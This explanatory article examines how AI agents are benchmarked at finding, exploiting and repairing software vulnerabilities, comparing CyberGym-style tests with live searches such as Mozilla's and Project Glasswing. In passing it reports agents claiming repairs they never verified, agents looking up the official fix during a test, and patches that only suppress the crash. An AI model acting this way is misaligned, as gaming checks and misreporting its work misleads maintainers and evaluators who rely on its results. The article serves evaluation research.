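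The tests that replaced CyberGym mostly measure how well an agent exploits known flaws, not how well it finds them. ExploitBench gives the agent a vulnerable build of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, together with the patch. ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks, supplies an input that already triggers the flaw. In both, the agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym with its production safeguards removed, against 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

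FrontierCyber comes closer to a search. Its challenges use real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some require finding a new vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none in the top category, Elite.

### Finding the flaw on record

Finding any crash in a large project is easier than finding a particular flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym, measures both on 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. The agent works in the project's own build environment without a description of any vulnerability. It must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the code without breaking the developers' tests. A final check with the original OSS-Fuzz input shows whether the agent repaired the recorded flaw or a different one.

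Each agent had 90 minutes and $10 per task, except in the last row, where Claude Opus 4.6 ran without a spending limit. The "patch only" column gives results from a separate test in which the agent received the crashing input and the error report. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Patch only | Triggered a flaw | Also repaired it, tests pass | Repaired the flaw on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
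| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 26.2 |

GPT-5.4 leads Gemini by 22 points when any flaw counts, but by fewer than two when only the recorded flaw counts. Of Gemini's successful repairs, 47% addressed the recorded flaw, compared with 34% of GPT-5.4's. The spending limit matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6, which costs more per token than its rivals, rose from last place to near the top when the limit was removed.

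The last column comes closest to measuring recall, since it gives the share of known flaws that an agent found and repaired in one attempt. It probably understates what the agents could do, because an agent's task ends once it has repaired one flaw. Shi and colleagues suggest telling agents to find as many flaws as they can and checking whether the recorded one is among them.

Puzzlingly, they describe successful agents as starting from a description of the vulnerability, which this setting withholds. If some runs did include one, the scores would be too high, since descriptions help a great deal. In the original CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, also withholds the description in its own CyberGym-style test.

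### What a crash leaves out

Sanitizers detect memory errors and a few related faults, so CyberGym and its successor cover almost only C and C++. Missing permission checks and hard-coded passwords don't cause crashes, so sanitizers don't detect them. Even within C, the benchmarks contain flaws that a fuzzer had already triggered, which may differ from those it never reached. Nong and colleagues also quote the builders of one executable benchmark, who warn that a program can pass every test and still have a flaw on a path that no test covers.

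The larger gap for anyone choosing a tool is that CyberGym does not measure false alarms on projects without vulnerabilities. Every task contains a vulnerability, so an agent is never wrong to say that one exists. Agents can also test one input after another without a penalty for those that fail. Shi and colleagues noticed agents claiming successful repairs that the agents had never checked, but do not report how often this happened.

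#### Answers the model may have seen

CyberGym's vulnerabilities became public between January 2017 and April 2025, so models' training data may include information about them. Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws made public before and after its knowledge cut-off. Three of the four models did about equally well on both. GPT-4.1 solved 133 of 1,365 older tasks (9.7%) and 8 of 142 newer ones (5.6%). That difference is not statistically significant, but eight successes are too few to rule out a real drop by half. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% on flaws from before its cut-off and 13.0% on later ones, which was also not a statistically significant difference.

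Nobody can repeat this comparison for the newest models. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cut-off for Mythos 5.1, for example, which is more than a year after the last flaw in CyberGym. Benchmarks can only keep adding new flaws, and results on exploitation suggest that new flaws matter. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench set but 39.0% on a version made from flaws of June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. The models may have learned the old flaws, or the new ones may be harder.

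An agent can also find the answer during the test. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 bugs. One agent in the study fetched the official fix from the web within its first four tool calls. Another copied an earlier, related fix from the project's version history. A third read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch.

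#### Crashes that stop without a repair

The same study shows that stopping a crash is weak evidence that a patch fixed the bug. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash in about 90% of cases, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests the project's developers had written for the real fix. For one PHP bug, one kind of patch rejected every unusual input, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to accept. Shi and colleagues run each project's existing tests, which catch some of these errors, but they still found a small fraction of patches that only guarded the line where the crash appeared.

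### Reports from live projects

A search of current code avoids the problem of memorised answers, because nobody has published the flaws it finds. Its results depend on who decides whether a report is valid.

Wang and colleagues ran agents on the newest versions of 431 projects without any description and examined each crash by hand. Mozilla judged the Firefox reports that Anthropic produced with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) gives a total of 112 reports in two weeks. Trail of Bits, a security company, publishes a running tally for its AI-assisted review of 70 open-source codebases. The largest search is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software.

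| Search | Reports | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on 431 projects | 16 crashes | 7 distinct new flaws | 44% |
| GPT-5 on 431 projects | 56 crashes | 22 distinct new flaws | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | 112 reports | 22 security flaws | 20% |
| Trail of Bits on 70 codebases | 2,036 reports | 466 merged fixes | 23% |
| Mythos Preview on open-source projects | 1,752 reports rated high or critical | 1,587 valid flaws | 91% |

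These shares are not comparable because the definition of a confirmed report differs from row to row. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from the 112 Firefox reports, so about 90% of the reports pointed to a bug worth fixing, though only 20% were security flaws. Several crashes can come from one flaw, which lowers the shares in the first two rows. The Trail of Bits share is merged fixes divided by all reports filed, and it could still rise because the projects had yet to merge another 213 proposed fixes.

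#### Disagreement over the Glasswing figures

Mythos Preview estimated that it had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found 90.6% valid but kept the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. The sampling error on these figures is small, but the assessed reports may not resemble the other 4,450, and the software's maintainers may not agree with the reviewers. These percentages also don't cover the findings that the model rated medium or low.

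Outcomes among maintainers look worse. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's count for 22 May, when it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Five months into the project, the security vendor VulnCheck counted 202 repairs and a larger number of withdrawn or duplicate reports. It doubts the validity rate, which Anthropic by then put at 91.4%.

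Correct reports can still have a low repair rate because repairs take time. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they cannot design fixes fast enough. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so it doesn't count against a tool's accuracy. Maintainers still spend time on duplicates, so a team choosing a tool should count them as a drawback.

The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are harder to explain. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainer received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false, one was a bug with no effect on security and one was a vulnerability. If 90.6% of all findings were valid, the chance that at least three of a project's five findings were false would be less than 1%. But with 281 projects, one or two such cases would be unsurprising, and a bad result is more likely to attract a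 blog post than a good one. Outcomes for every project would show whether curl was exceptional.

#### Firefox, Linux and Chrome

Mozilla's later search found far more vulnerabilities. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla said that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, Mozilla's agents write and run a test case for each suspected bug before they report it. The search therefore checks suspected bugs by running code, as CyberGym does, and people see only the ones that the tests confirm.

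The number 271 is open to dispute. OODA Loop's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that only three were credited directly to the model and that many of the others appear to be minor bugs or precautionary changes that do not qualify for a public CVE. The total also omits any reports Mozilla rejected, so it cannot be used to calculate precision. The figures described earlier for the surge of AI-found flaws in Linux and Chrome have the same limitation, because they count only what the developers accepted.

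The project-scale study discussed earlier is more informative on this point because its researchers kept the rejected reports. In that study, Codex judged two of its own 22 warnings to be false.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

None of these searches gives recall directly, because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain, but the overlap between two searches allows a rough estimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second.

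In the search of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found seven new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. GPT-5 therefore found four of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 had identified independently, a recall of 57%. If GPT-5 found the same share of all the flaws, the projects contain about 22 / 0.57, or 38, of which the two models together found 25.

The estimate of GPT-5's recall rests on only seven flaws, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 25% to 84%, which implies a total between 26 and 88. The method also assumes that a flaw found by one model is no easier than average for the other. Models with similar training probably find the same easy flaws, which would make the recall estimate too high and the total too low. The result covers only flaws that such an agent could find and trigger.

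The systems tested in CyberGym also overlapped little in what they solved. The best of the 11 models reproduced 17.9% of the flaws, while all 11 together reproduced 27.2%. Four different agent programs running GPT-4.1 together solved 18.4% of the tasks they shared, nearly twice the best single result. Some of that gain would come from repetition, because one model run four times would also solve different tasks on different tries. But repetition probably explains only part of it, because Shi and colleagues found that an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again unless it gets feedback on its first attempt.

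For a security team, this makes a single search weak evidence that a project is safe. It also means a second model can be worth running even if it scores lower than the first, provided it finds different flaws.

### Why agents do better than the function-level tests suggest

Most language models had a net score close to zero in the paired tests described earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points in the test by Cichoń and Dmitruk, and with AWS's direct prompt it flagged 96% of the safe samples. Yet it caused a memory-safety crash at 61.5% of the entry points in Anthropic's search of patched code.

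The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In a function-level test, the model must judge every function it is shown, and each wrong answer lowers its score. An agent chooses where to look, can read the calling code, and needs only one success per project. If a guess is wrong, the program runs normally and the agent tries something else.

The check matters most where flaws are rare. If the earlier detector, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, scans 12,800 functions of which 100 are vulnerable, it raises 90 correct alarms and 1,270 false ones, a precision of 7%. Suppose an agent then tries to trigger each alleged flaw, succeeds for 70% of the real ones, and for 1% of the false alarms produces a crash that no attacker could cause in practice. The team would receive 63 real findings and about 13 false ones, a precision of 83%. The detector would be no better at telling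 vulnerable functions from safe ones, and recall would fall from 90% to 63%. At $10 for each of the 1,360 attempts, the check would cost $13,600.

Low precision is therefore a less serious problem for a detector than the function-level studies imply, as long as flaws of the relevant kind can be triggered automatically and somebody pays for the attempts. Trained detectors such as LineVul cannot write a crashing input, but they could rank functions so that an agent starts with the most suspicious ones. The ranking would have to stay accurate on new projects, and most of the evidence on that is discouraging.

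The paired tests measure whether a model recognises that a repair has removed a flaw. The agents' results are less informative about this, and they come mostly from C and C++ code. To find missing permission checks in a web application, a company would have to write its own automatic test of what each user should be able to see.

The rate of false claims is still missing, and CyberGym's material could help measure it. Researchers could give an agent the repaired versions of the projects, let it report whatever it considers a flaw, and have people check every claim, including those without a crash. Some claims would be new flaws, as happened nine times in the original study, and the rest would show how much of a maintainer's time the agent wastes.
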